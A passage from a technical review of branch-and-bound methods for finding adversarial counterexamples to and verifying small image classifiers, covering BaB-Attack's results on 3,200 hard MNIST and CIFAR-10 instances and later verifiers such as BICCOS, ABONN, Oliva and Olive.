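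1. Fix every neuron in its more common state, and require its input to have the matching sign.
2. Ask the solver for a solution, and return it if there is one.
3. Otherwise, free the neuron with the smallest bias and go back to step 2.

The statistics determine the order of step 3. If a neuron is off for only 62% of inputs, fixing it as off was little more than a guess, so freeing it is likely to bring back many solutions.

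Docena and colleagues tested this greedy method on networks that distinguish speed-limit signs from stop signs in grey images of 14 by 14 pixels. With 20 seconds per attempt, the method found a sensitive sample for each of five networks with 60 to 120 hidden neurons, after freeing between 1 and 13 of the neurons. Z3 solved the full problem in about a minute on the smallest network but timed out on most of the others. A network with 180 hidden neurons was too large for the greedy method as well.

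The running times show that the solver had not ruled out the patterns it gave up on. On a network with 90 hidden neurons, the first 13 attempts failed, the 14th succeeded, and the whole search took 264 seconds. With a limit of 60 seconds per attempt, the 14th attempt was again the first to succeed, but the total rose to 784 seconds. Both totals fit 13 attempts that reached the time limit and a 14th that took about four seconds. The method therefore saved time by moving on quickly to a slightly larger problem that was easy to solve.

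The researchers also describe the search as complete in theory, since it would consider every combination given enough time. But the printed algorithm stops one step too early. It frees the last neuron and then reports that there is no solution without calling the solver again, so it would miss a sensitive sample that needs the most biased neuron in its rarer state. One more solver call at the end would correct this.

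BaB-Attack's pool is smaller than a training set, but its members all lie in the allowed region around one image and nearly violate the property. Training data shows how the network behaves on ordinary inputs. Using it made sense for sensitive samples, which should look like slightly altered training images, but the neurons that matter for a counterexample may be the few in an unusual state.

### Local search around a near miss

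The local search starts at a leaf of the tree, because a near miss has a complete activation pattern. BaB-Attack uses large neighbourhood search, a standard method in integer programming. It keeps most of the near miss's pattern, frees a selected set of neurons, and uses the MIP solver to find the lowest margin over all combinations of those neurons' states. According to Zhang and colleagues, starting another PGD run from the near miss did not help, because PGD or a stronger attack had already optimised the inputs in the pool.

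The attack frees neuron i if the pool's disagreement on it is at least a second threshold, C̄. Disagreement is 1 − c(i), the share of the pool on the minority side. In the pool of ten where nine agree, disagreement is 0.1, so the attack frees the neuron if C̄ = 0.1 and leaves it as it is in the chosen near miss if C̄ = 0.3.

In F, a typical near miss from 500 random descents has six coordinates right, at 0.7, and four wrong, at −1, with a margin of 1.4. Which coordinates are right varies between near misses. With C̄ = 0.3, the local search would usually free most of the ten first neurons. If these include the four in the wrong state, a single sub-MIP can switch all four on and reach a margin of −0.4. DeepSoI, which flips one neuron at a time, would need four flips, and this works in F because each flip lowers the margin. The sub-MIP can also handle cases where single flips fail because several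 neurons have to change together and changing any one of them alone raises the margin.

The original near miss is a valid solution of its sub-MIP, so the sub-MIP's true minimum is never higher than the starting margin. If the new solution is still not a counterexample, it goes into the pool and can start another round. Updating the pool may change which neurons' states differ across its solutions, so the next sub-MIP can cover different patterns even from the same starting point.

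### The published thresholds

In their appendix, Zhang and colleagues give C = 1.0 for diving and C̄ = 0.0 for the local search. With C = 1.0, diving fixes a neuron only if every near miss in the pool has it in the same state. The value for the local search is harder to interpret, because disagreement is never below zero and so the condition "at least 0.0" holds for every neuron. Read literally, the local search frees every neuron and solves the original mixed-integer program with a shorter time limit.

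The experiments probably did not do this. On the larger MNIST network, adding the local search produced counterexamples within minutes, while the full program took over half an hour on average when it succeeded. More likely, the rule is that disagreement must be greater than zero. The local search would then free every neuron on which at least one near miss differs from the others, and leave the rest fixed. Anyone reproducing the results should check this comparison in the released code.

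Under the stricter rule, the local search would fix exactly the neurons that diving fixes, in the same states, so it would solve the same sub-MIP whichever near miss it started from. That sub-MIP would differ from the top-down ones only in leaving out the beam's constraints. The choice of near miss could still affect how quickly the solver finds a good solution, but not which solutions are possible.

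Both searches would also share a weakness. If some neuron is off in every near miss but on in every counterexample, no sub-MIP with these constraints can find a counterexample until the pool gains an input with that neuron on. Inputs from the beam search are valuable because they come from subproblems with different fixed neurons and can include such an input. A threshold C̄ above zero would make the local search smaller and faster but would fix even more neurons, including some that are on in some near misses and off in others.

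### What the beam search gives up

The search can safely discard a subproblem with a positive bound, but the sampling step can drop the subproblem that contains the only counterexample, and the beam search never returns to it. If the bounds ruled out nothing, a beam of 16 would hold about one in a million of the 16.8 million subproblems after three rounds. With nearly uniform sampling, a violation confined to one subproblem would almost certainly be lost by then. The search can do better because bounds do rule out subproblems, a violation may extend over many patterns (1,024 in F), and the MIP solver takes over long before the search reaches the leaves.

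A failed run therefore leaves the question open. Since the sampling is random, a second run might also succeed where the first did not.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the beam search would be complete if it backtracked, keeping a record of the subproblems it left out and returning to them when the current branches were exhausted. Storing these subproblems would take little memory at first, because each is only a list of fixed neurons. In the example with B = 4,096, the search would have at most about 49,000 of them after 13 rounds. But each one can branch into an enormous tree, and the researchers judged that a full search would take too much time and memory to be feasible on networks with thousands of neurons. They chose instead to look for counterexamples as fast as possible.

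Adding backtracking to the beam search would not make it complete without changes to the sub-MIPs. A sub-MIP that times out does not rule out a counterexample. One that finishes with diving constraints has searched only the activation patterns that match the pool's common states, so the rest of its subproblem could still contain a counterexample. A complete version could discard a subproblem only after obtaining a positive bound, finishing a sub-MIP without diving constraints, or fully searching everything below it.

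### BaB-Attack in α,β-CROWN

The attack and the verifier share most of their components. Zhang and colleagues said in their 2022 conference slides that they had integrated BaB-Attack into α,β-CROWN. The attack is meant for cases where someone needs to know the exact robustness of a model small enough for a verifier, and it requires access to all of the network's weights. It fits naturally after the initial attacks and an unsuccessful proof attempt, since it can reuse the bounds and the GPU code.

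Ordinary use of the verifier relies more on gradient attacks. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, the reference page for a MATLAB interface to α,β-CROWN introduced in 2026, lists PGD as the default, with 64 random restarts of 100 steps each before verification begins. Users can instead choose a PGD variant with more diverse outputs, that variant with a different loss, or a boundary attack, and can change when PGD runs. The interface has no setting for a beam search, a candidate pool or diving. The verifier itself may still include BaB-Attack, but a failed search run through this interface may not have used it.

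## What BaB-Attack found on 3,200 unresolved images

To test BaB-Attack, Zhang and colleagues looked for hard instances on eight networks, labelled A to H. They started with all 10,000 MNIST or CIFAR-10 test images for each network.

### Selecting the hard instances

The researchers first ran three attacks on every image that the network classified correctly. Two were versions of PGD aimed at each wrong label in turn, with 500 random restarts of 1,000 steps each. One of these also chose its starting points so that the network's outputs varied widely. The third attack was AutoAttack. The surviving images had each withstood at least a million PGD steps. The researchers then ran α,β-CROWN on these images and counted an image as a hard instance if it found no proof.

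Network G had no hard instances, and network H had one. Both networks came from the study by Tjeng and colleagues, in which PGD with a single random start missed 161 violations on one and 77 on the other. On G, the stronger attacks raised the error under attack from PGD's 48.23% to 49.85%, compared with the MIP solver's 49.84%. On H, they reached 77.56%, slightly above the solver's 77.29%, because the solver had run out of time on some images. These figures suggest that both teams tested the same trained weights. If so, a better gradient attack would have avoided practically all of the misses on these two networks.

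G and H had been trained to be easy to verify, and the other six were harder. A to D were trained on adversarial examples, E on a mixture of adversarial examples and a provable defence, and F in the ordinary way. Together they had 3,200 hard instances.

### Eighty-eight counterexamples

BaB-Attack and a plain MIP solver each had eight processor cores and up to an hour per image, and BaB-Attack also used a GPU. The plain solver was a strong baseline because it used the same tight neuron bounds as BaB-Attack's sub-MIPs. Each method's time below is an average over the images on which that method succeeded.

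| Model | Dataset and ε | Proved safe | Broken by earlier attacks | Hard instances | Found by MIP solver | Seconds, MIP solver | Found by BaB-Attack | Seconds, BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MNIST, 0.3 | 8,171 | 1,576 | 47 | 20 | 66 | 20 | 36 |
| B | MNIST, 0.3 | 6,746 | 2,271 | 616 | 20 | 2,210 | 32 | 167 |
| C | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 4,748 | 1,664 | 151 | 3 | 989 | 3 | 55 |
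| D | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 4,965 | 1,643 | 265 | 1 | 867 | 1 | 96 |
| E | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 4,435 | 2,069 | 914 | 3 | 1,852 | 6 | 108 |
| F | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 900 | 4,207 | 1,207 | 9 | 938 | 26 | 66 |
| Total | | 29,965 | 13,430 | 3,200 | 56 | | 88 | |

BaB-Attack found counterexamples for 88 of the 3,200 images, or 2.75%, and the MIP solver found them for 56. The two methods found equal numbers on A, C and D. On B, E and F, BaB-Attack found 64, twice as many as the solver.

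On every model except A, BaB-Attack's successes were also 9 to 18 times faster on average than the solver's, though the two averages don't cover the same images. On A, many runs took about ten seconds, mostly start-up time. On B, the solver's 20 successes took an average of 37 minutes, so the one-hour limit probably cut off others. BaB-Attack's 32 successes took less than three minutes on average, so a longer limit would probably have added few.

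The averages leave out the 3,112 failed searches. If each of those had used its full hour, BaB-Attack would have spent about 35 hours per counterexample. The real figure is lower because the attack usually stopped sooner, but it is still far more than the table's averages of two or three minutes.

### How much the gradient attacks had missed

These numbers are small next to what the earlier attacks had found. On model B, those attacks had broken 2,271 images, and BaB-Attack added 32. This lowers the upper limit on the network's robust accuracy from 73.6% to 73.3%, and the figure changes by no more than 0.3 percentage points on any of the other models.

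Across all six models, the 88 new counterexamples make up 0.65% of the 13,518 violations then known, so the gradient attacks and AutoAttack had missed at least that share. If every hard instance had a counterexample, the share would be 19%. The range is narrowest on model A, from 1.3% to 2.9%, and widest on model E, from 0.3% to 31%. The new counterexamples prove that strong attacks miss real violations, but the number missed is highly uncertain because about 97% of the hard instances remained undecided.

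BaB-Attack's failures do little to narrow the range, because its beam search can discard the only subproblem with a counterexample. If the MIP solver finished without finding a counterexample, it proved the image safe, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how often this happened. On A, where the solver's successes took only about a minute, it may well have proved many of the other 27 images safe.

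The BaB-Attack paper also compares the lowest margins reached on images that no method broke. On the four plotted models (A, B, E and F), BaB-Attack reached noticeably lower margins than AutoAttack or either version of PGD. So the gradient attacks often stopped above the true minimum on these images too, although that minimum may still be positive.

### Were the other attacks given a fair chance?

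Zhang and colleagues also ran six further attacks on all 3,200 images:

| Attack | Counterexamples found | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, 20 restarts of 7,000 queries | 7 (4 on A, 3 on B) | 8 to 12 |
| AutoAttack with more expensive settings | 2 (both on A) | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Distributional attack, 100 steps | 2 (1 on B, 1 on F) | under 0.1 |
| FAB, 50 restarts of 100 steps | 0 | about 3 |
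| Gradient steps with momentum, 20 steps | 0 | under 0.1 |
| Gradient steps on randomly varied inputs, 50 steps | 0 | under 0.5 |
| BaB-Attack | 88 | 36 to 167, successes only |

The comparison was unfair in computing time. Most of the six ran for a fraction of a second, while BaB-Attack could run for an hour. Square Attack could have made about 280 restarts instead of 20 in the 167 seconds that BaB-Attack took, on average, to succeed on B.

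The choice of images also favours BaB-Attack. A long series of gradient attacks had already failed on each one, so another gradient attack was likely to fail for the same reasons. The comparison excludes the 13,430 images on which the earlier attacks had succeeded, and BaB-Attack might have missed some of those. The results show what it adds after gradient attacks, which is how Zhang and colleagues recommend using it, but not that it would find more violations if used alone.

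However, extra time for a few thousand more steps would probably not have helped the gradient attacks much, since a million PGD steps had already failed on these images. BaB-Attack also found 32 more counterexamples than the MIP solver, which is the fairest comparison for time because it had the same time limit and number of processor cores.

Square Attack, which uses no gradients, had seven successes, all on A and B, the two MNIST networks trained on adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues listed a gradient-free attack succeeding where gradient attacks fail as a warning sign of masked gradients. Some of BaB-Attack's 52 successes on A and B may therefore be cases where the gradients were of little use, and a longer random search might also have found these counterexamples. Square Attack found no counterexamples on the CIFAR-10 networks, where BaB-Attack found 36.

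### Which part of the search does the work

Zhang and colleagues ran partial versions of BaB-Attack on A and B to see what each component contributed. The simplest version went down the tree at random. The others used a beam search guided by lower bounds, with or without diving (fixing the neurons on which the near misses agree) and the bottom-up local search around near misses.

| Version | Found on A, of 20 | Seconds | Found on B, of 616 | Seconds |
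|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random top-down search | 8 | 39 | 4 | 49 |
| Beam search guided by bounds | 16 | 44 | 6 | 418 |
| Guided beam search and diving | 16 | 42 | 10 | 102 |
| Guided beam search and local search | 20 | 39 | 31 | 150 |
| All components | 20 | 36 | 32 | 167 |

On A, using bounds to guide the search doubled the number of successes from 8 to 16. But the test covered only 20 of A's 47 hard instances, the same number that the full method broke. If these were the same 20 images, which seems likely, the full method's perfect score results from how the images were selected, and only the partial versions' scores are informative.

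On B, the larger network, guidance raised the count only from 4 to 6. Since the search is random and the researchers report a single count for each version, a difference of two could easily be chance. Diving raised the count from 6 to 10, but added only one when the local search was already running. The local search had the largest effect, raising the count from 6 to 31.

Without the local search, BaB-Attack did worse on B than the plain MIP solver, which found 20 counterexamples. The guided beam search found half as many, even with diving. This is surprising because the top-down part also uses a MIP solver and starts it on subproblems that should be easier. A likely explanation is that the beam search often fixed some neurons in states that ruled out every counterexample before the solver started. Nearly uniform sampling makes such mistakes common. The plain solver avoids them but has to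 search the whole problem.

The local search starts from a near miss, in which most of the neurons that matter may already be in the right state. Much of its success on B therefore seems to depend on the low-compute gradient attacks that supply the first near misses. In that sense, BaB-Attack continues PGD's search as much as it starts a new one from the root of the tree.

The table doesn't show whether the local search needs the beam search, because no version ran the local search alone. The beam search might be supplying near misses that PGD could not reach, or it might be contributing almost nothing. A run with only the local search and the initial PGD pool would settle this, as would a count of which component produced each of the 32 counterexamples.

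The average times are a poor guide to how much each part helps. On B, guided beam search averaged 418 seconds over six images and random search averaged 49 seconds over four, so one or two difficult successes could account for the whole difference.

### What later verifiers proved about the same networks

Verifiers have improved since 2022, and several of these networks are still standard benchmarks. They come from *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020), which studied networks trained without regard to how easy they would be to verify. Later papers call them by other names. Judging by their layer sizes and accuracies, B is the MNIST network CNN-A-Adv and E is the CIFAR-10 network CNN-A-Mix, while C and D are probably CNN-A-Adv-4 and CNN-A-Adv. (Zhang and colleagues' appendix lists A instead of B among the networks from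 this source, but A has only about 53,000 parameters. The source gives about 200,000 for this architecture, which is much closer to B.)

*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) introduced BICCOS, an extension of α,β-CROWN. When BICCOS proves a subproblem safe, it turns the result into a constraint on the whole problem, whereas an ordinary verifier doesn't use the result elsewhere in the tree. For example, if it proves that the subproblem in which neurons 1 and 3 are both off is safe, it requires at least one of them to be on everywhere else. It then tries to prove the same result with fewer fixed neurons, because a shorter constraint rules out more patterns. The constraints remove only patterns already proved safe, so no counterexample is lost.

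The next table shows how many images on each network remained undecided after attacks and verification. The counts assume 200 images per network, which is consistent with the published percentages being multiples of 0.5. β-CROWN is the basic branch-and-bound method in α,β-CROWN, and GCP-CROWN adds cutting planes from a MIP solver. For BICCOS, the table uses the best of its three published settings on each network. Every method had 200 seconds per image.

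| Model | Name in later papers | Undecided, β-CROWN | Undecided, GCP-CROWN | Undecided, BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 11 | 12 | 0 |
| C | CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv-4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| D | CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| E | CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 21 | 11 | 9 |
| Total | | 47 | 29 | 13 |

BICCOS proved 34 of the 47 undecided images safe, leaving 13. On B, it proved that every image the attacks had failed to break was safe, although its default setting left two undecided. The attacks had therefore broken every image that could be broken in this sample of 200.

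This fits BaB-Attack's low success rate on B, where it found counterexamples for about 5% of the hard instances. If the rest had none, a random sample of 11 would contain only safe images more than half the time. But 11 images are too few to rule out a much higher share. Even if 20% of the hard instances had a counterexample, a sample of 11 would include none of them about one time in eleven.

Later work proved few or no further images safe on these networks. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses the linear constraints from bound propagation to cut away parts of the input box that are already proved safe. Adding it to BICCOS sped up the proofs on all four networks but did not raise the share of images proved safe on any. It did raise that share on B from 71% to 74% when added to plain β-CROWN.

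More computing time alone would not have had the same effect as better constraints. In *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) ran α,β-CROWN on CNN-B-Adv, a larger relative of D with about two million parameters. Attacks had failed on 62% of the images. α,β-CROWN proved 40% safe with a 30-second limit and 42% with a 2,000-second limit. Their own method solves many small MIPs in which only a few selected neurons have an exact on/off switch. On six difficult networks, it cut the share of undecided images from 20–58% to 8–15%. Each MIP is still a relaxation, so the method settled these images by proving them safe.

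### A lower ceiling on the misses, but no new attacks

Models B to E had 1,946 hard instances in 2022. Judging by the BICCOS results, today's verifiers would leave roughly 500 to 650 of these undecided, most of them on E, if the 200-image samples are representative. The lower figure comes from multiplying each network's hard instances in 2022 by the share that BICCOS left undecided on that network, and the higher one from scaling up the sample counts directly.

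The earlier attacks had broken 7,647 images on these four networks. As of 2022, they might have missed as many as 20% of the violations. With 500 to 650 images left undecided, that upper limit falls to about 6% to 8%. The lower limit is still about 0.5%, based on BaB-Attack's 42 counterexamples on these networks. The new upper limit is an estimate because it is based on 13 undecided images, and it doesn't cover A or F. The omission of F matters most because F had more hard instances than any other model and 26 of the 88 counterexamples.

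None of this progress came from attacks. *Clip-and-Verify* and the BICCOS paper report the same share of images that no attack had broken on all four networks, so they show no newly broken image. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that simulates two levels of splits before choosing a neuron. They began each run of α,β-CROWN with an attack, for which they cite the BaB-Attack paper. With or without the rule, the verifier settled 141 of 200 images on B and 83 on E. BICCOS had proved more, 153 and 97. Davis and colleagues' totals are meant to include proofs and counterexamples, so they don't show whether the attack broke any image that earlier ones had missed.

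*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) still uses networks from this family, but it measures changes to an image by Euclidean length, so its proofs don't settle any of the 3,200 images. Its upper limit on robust accuracy comes from PGD, so an image with a violation that PGD misses would look like a robust image that the method failed to verify.

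## 2025 and 2026: visiting first the subproblems most likely to hold a counterexample

BaB-Attack reaches deep subproblems quickly because it drops most of the others. Two verifiers from 2025, ABONN and Oliva, keep every subproblem that might contain a violation and change only the visiting order, so they can still prove a property given enough time. The order matters mainly when the property is violated because, as *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) explains, the search can then stop at the first leaf with a violation.

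### A score made of bound and depth

Fukuda and colleagues introduced ABONN in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*. An overlapping team, Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, followed with Oliva. Both verifiers give each unresolved subproblem the same score:

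λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · p/p_min.

Here p is the subproblem's lower bound, depth is the number of neurons fixed so far, and K is the number of ReLUs in the network. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and both teams set it to 0.5. A subproblem scores minus infinity once it is proved safe, and plus infinity if its relaxation optimum is a real counterexample. The papers don't define p_min, but it is presumably the lowest bound in the tree, because they place the score between 0 and 1.

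The bound term favours subproblems in which the relaxed network violates the property by a wide margin. The depth term favours those with many fixed neurons, where the relaxation is tighter and a negative bound is more likely to indicate a real counterexample.

With λ = 0.5, K = 100 and p_min = −4, a subproblem at depth 6 with a bound of −1 scores 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.155. One at depth 2 with a bound of −3 scores 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.385, so the verifier visits it first. The four extra levels add only 0.02 to the deeper subproblem's score.

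Depth matters even less in a larger network. One of the CIFAR-10 networks in the experiments has 6,244 ReLUs, so 20 extra levels of depth offset a difference in bounds of only 0.3% of p_min. With λ = 0.5, the search visits subproblems in almost the same order as worst-bound-first search.

The ten-input example F shows the effect. Suppose again that the verifier splits the first neuron of each input in turn, and count the splits it makes before it selects the subproblem with the violation. (To isolate the effect of the order, the table again leaves out the shortcut of testing the relaxation optimum at the root.)

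| Order of visits | Splits before the violating subproblem |
|---|---|
| First come, first served | 766 |
| Worst bound first (λ = 0) | 632 |
| Score with λ = 0.5, K = 20 | 329 |
| Score with λ = 0.5, K = 2,000 | 632 |
| Score with λ = 0.7, K = 20 | 10 |

The row with K = 2,000 describes the same function with 1,980 additional neurons that are always on and have no effect. These neurons shrink the depth term so much that the benefit disappears. The search would go straight down to the violation in that network only if λ exceeded 0.994. Dividing by the number of unstable neurons instead of K would avoid this, since only those neurons need splitting.

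### Greedy search, annealing and tree search

ABONN and Oliva both pass scores up the tree, so each subproblem already split carries the best score among its descendants. To choose the next split, both start at the root and pick one of the two halves at each level until they reach an unsplit subproblem, but they use different rules to pick the half.

The greedy version of Oliva always takes the half with the higher score, which leads it to the highest-scoring subproblem in the tree. When the score is misleading, greedy search stays in the wrong branch until the scores there fall below those elsewhere. Splitting raises the bounds, so the scores usually fall, but this can take a long time.

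Suppose each input of F also has the cancelling pair of neurons for which the triangle relaxation is misleading. The half without the violation then has the lower of the two bounds at all ten levels. With λ = 0.5, greedy search splits more than 2,000 other subproblems before it selects the one with the violation. First-come-first-served search selects it after 1,023 to 2,046 splits, depending on which half it visits first. Greedy search can therefore be slower than first-come-first-served search when the bounds are consistently misleading.

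Oliva's other version borrows from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that accepts many poor choices early on and fewer later. Write R₁ for the higher of the two scores, R₂ for the lower and T for the temperature. The verifier computes

exp((R₂ − R₁)/T)

and, with this probability, picks one of the halves by a fair coin toss. Otherwise it takes the higher-scoring half. The temperature starts at 1 and falls by 1% before each split. For scores of 0.385 and 0.155, the chance of taking the weaker half is about 40% at the start, 27% after 100 splits and 0.5% after 300.

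Annealing can therefore explore a branch with a misleadingly low score, but mostly in the first few hundred splits. After that it behaves like greedy search. A new run with different random choices gives it another chance to explore such a branch.

ABONN uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, with a selection rule called UCB1. It takes the half with the higher value of

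R + c · √(2 ln N / n),

where R is the half's score, n is the number of subproblems already in that half's part of the tree, and N is the number in its parent's part. Fukuda and colleagues set c to 0.2. The square root acts as a bonus for neglected branches. It shrinks as a branch grows and rises slowly while the search is busy elsewhere.

If the same two scores stay constant, ABONN first splits the weaker half after three splits in the stronger one, and returns to it after 20, 71 and 215 splits. UCB1 never abandons a branch, but its visits to a weaker one soon become rare. It is also deterministic, so rerunning the program with the same settings repeats the same search. In the example with cancelling pairs, the violation lies behind ten unfavourable choices in a row, and an occasional visit to the weaker half at the top of the tree covers only part of the path to it.

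With all three policies, a misleading score costs time but cannot produce a false proof, because they discard only subproblems with positive bounds.

### What the verifiers solved

Fukuda and colleagues tested ABONN on 552 problems from two fully connected MNIST networks and three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. Their main baseline used the same bounds and the same rule for choosing neurons but visited subproblems in the order they were created. ABONN solved 397 problems, compared with 230 for the baseline and 249 for α,β-CROWN. The whole gain over the baseline came from CIFAR-10, where ABONN solved 248 problems and the baseline solved 76. On MNIST, ABONN solved slightly fewer than the baseline, 149 compared with 154.

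The paper's abstract reports speedups over the baseline of up to 15.2 times on MNIST and 24.7 times on CIFAR-10, but its discussion of the results gives CIFAR-10 speedups of around 20 to 80 times.

Zhang, Bandara and colleagues tested Oliva on 690 problems, with the same time limit and a similar baseline. They also included NeuralSAT, a verifier based on techniques from logic solvers. NeuralSAT began with a quick random attack.

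| Network | Problems | First come, first served | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Oliva, greedy | Oliva, annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 100 | 96 | 87 | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 78 | 65 | 44 | 54 | 67 | 53 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 173 | 42 | 58 | 70 | 154 | 159 |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 143 | 33 | 55 | 55 | 92 | 87 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 196 | 40 | 63 | 65 | 131 | 112 |
| Total | 690 | 276 | 307 | 343 | 539 | 510 |

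The largest speedups over the baseline were about 25 times on MNIST and 80 times on CIFAR-10. The median speedup was much smaller, at 2.2 times for both versions of Oliva. On the MNIST networks, the medians were between 1.0 and 1.2, and in the worst case the greedy version took 50 times as long as the baseline.

Annealing did not improve on greedy search overall. It solved 11 problems that greedy search missed but missed 40 that greedy search solved. In a separate test of cooling rates on the Wide network, annealing beat greedy search on average only at the slowest rate, where the temperature fell by 0.1% per split, and only by 7%.

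Annealing's random choices did help on some difficult problems. On 34 problems with counterexamples, repeated annealing runs found several that ABONN missed, including one that ABONN did not find even when run past the time limit. However, this comparison favours annealing because repeated runs use more computing time in total.

### Faster counterexamples, and gains that the order cannot explain

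The conference version of the Oliva paper separates problems with a counterexample from those the verifiers proved safe. The next table gives the greedy version's speedups over the first-come-first-served baseline.

| Network | Median, all problems | Mean, all problems | Mean, violated | Mean, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 1.04 | 2.49 | 4.29 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 1.10 | 1.38 | 1.31 | 1.07 |
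| CIFAR-10 Base | 6.93 | 13.73 | 3.07 | 1.40 |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 2.80 | 5.37 | 2.86 | 1.38 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 2.95 | 7.48 | 1.36 | 0.84 |

On every network, the speedup was larger for violated problems than for proved ones, as expected if the order helps find counterexamples. Annealing showed the same pattern, with mean speedups of 1.5 to 6.0 on violated problems and 0.9 to 1.5 on proved ones.

The violated column covers only problems for which both Oliva and the baseline found a counterexample, and the proved column also appears to be limited to problems that both proved. This would explain why the Base network's overall mean of 13.73 is so much higher than its mean in either of those columns. Most of the large ratios come from problems on which the baseline ran out of time.

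These timeouts are hard to attribute to the order of visits. In the published algorithms, the choice of the next neuron depends only on the neurons already fixed in that subproblem, so a proof needs the same tree and the same number of bounds in any order. Fukuda and colleagues also saw faster proofs on their Deep network and suggested that the search order had led to better choices of neurons, but the order cannot affect those choices in the published algorithm.

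Better ordering probably doesn't explain all of Oliva's additional successes, because it would help almost exclusively on problems that have counterexamples. The greedy version solved 271 problems that the baseline did not. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran Oliva on 500 problems from the same five networks and obtained 284 proofs and only 44 counterexamples. Unless the two sets of problems differ greatly, many of the 271 were proofs, and some other difference between the programs must have made Oliva faster.

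The similar results of the two Oliva versions also suggest that the score was not the main cause of the speedup. If it had been, randomising the choices should have reduced the speedup. Annealing heavily randomises its early choices, yet its median speedup was almost identical to that of greedy search.

### How strong were the baselines?

First come, first served is a weak baseline for a search that follows the bounds, because worst-bound-first search also follows them and is no harder to implement. The closest test of worst-bound-first search is in the conference version of the Oliva paper, which varies λ on 25 problems from the Wide network. With λ = 0, greedy search is exactly worst-bound-first search.

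| λ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean speedup over first come, first served | 3.39 | 4.04 | 4.24 | 4.69 | 4.23 | 4.21 | 4.13 |

In the table, worst-bound-first search alone achieves most of the speedup, and adding depth brings a further gain of about 40%. But because this network has 6,244 ReLUs, the published formula should order the subproblems in nearly the same way for any λ up to 0.8, except where bounds are almost equal. The large differences in the table suggest that running times varied by chance or that the program scales depth differently from the paper. With only 25 problems, 12 of which the baseline had left unsolved, the peak at λ = 0.5 is weak evidence for that setting.

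α,β-CROWN was at a disadvantage too. The test machine had eight processor cores and 16 GB of memory, and the hardware list in the paper mentions no GPU, for which α,β-CROWN is designed. The researchers describe its configuration as the default branch-and-bound settings. If its usual PGD attack was off, it may also have missed counterexamples that it would normally find within seconds.

Oliva's choice of test problems limits what its results show about gradient attacks. For each image, the experiments used a radius between 0 and 16/255 at which the baseline had to split at least once. This excludes problems that the relaxation settles at the root, but not those that PGD would solve immediately. Strong attacks had failed on all 3,200 of BaB-Attack's hard instances, whereas Oliva's counterexamples may include many that an ordinary attack would have found. The experiments therefore support using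 the new order to speed up a verifier, but they don't show that it finds violations that attacks miss.

### What a low bound indicates

The score rests on the assumption that a very negative bound makes a counterexample more likely. Write m for the true minimum margin in a subproblem and g for the looseness of its relaxation, which is never negative. Then

p = m − g.

Ranking subproblems by p therefore ranks them by m only if g is about the same for all of them. With the cancelling pairs, the half without a violation has a bound of −1.55 and a true minimum of 0.2, so g is 1.75. In the other half, the bound of −0.25 is exact, so g is 0.

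The formula also explains the depth term. If two subproblems have the same bound and the deeper one has a tighter relaxation, its true minimum is lower. This argument doesn't determine how much weight to give depth relative to the bound, because that depends on how much each split tightens the relaxation.

Measurements by Ren and colleagues show that the two terms usually work against each other. They recorded the trees that α,β-CROWN built for their 500 problems and compared each subproblem's bound with its parent's. The bound stayed the same or rose in 96.6% of pairs on the four-layer MNIST network, and in at least 99.7% on the other four. (It can fall because α,β-CROWN adjusts its relaxation again for each subproblem.) A low bound therefore often means only that the verifier has not split a subproblem much yet.

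Comparing two halves of the same split avoids this bias, since both have the same depth. But g can still differ between them, because fixing a neuron on removes a different amount of relaxation error than fixing it off. In BaB-Attack's component tests, bounds doubled the number of successes on one network but barely changed it on another, which also suggests that their usefulness varies.

In Oliva's test with λ = 1, the verifier used bounds only to discard subproblems and otherwise went as deep as it could, choosing at random between equally deep subproblems. Its mean speedup was 4.13, compared with 3.39 when it chose subproblems by bounds alone, so low bounds were no better a guide than depth on those 25 problems.

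A more direct test would take problems with known counterexamples and, at each split where only one half contains a counterexample, record whether that half has the lower bound. A rate well above 50% would support the premise. Repeating the test with a tighter relaxation would show how much of the error is due to looseness.

### Reusing an old tree and skipping levels

Results from checking a similar network may help a verifier decide where to look first. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to networks whose weights have changed slightly, for example through pruning or storage at lower precision. Its verifier, Olive, uses the depths and bounds in the tree from verifying the original network to decide which parts to check first in the altered one. The tests covered 1,445 problems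 from 15 altered networks. Olive was clearly faster than Ivan, an earlier method that also reuses the tree, on problems with counterexamples, and about as fast on problems it proved safe. Olive's guidance depends on the two networks being similar, so one version also explores branches that looked unpromising in the old tree.

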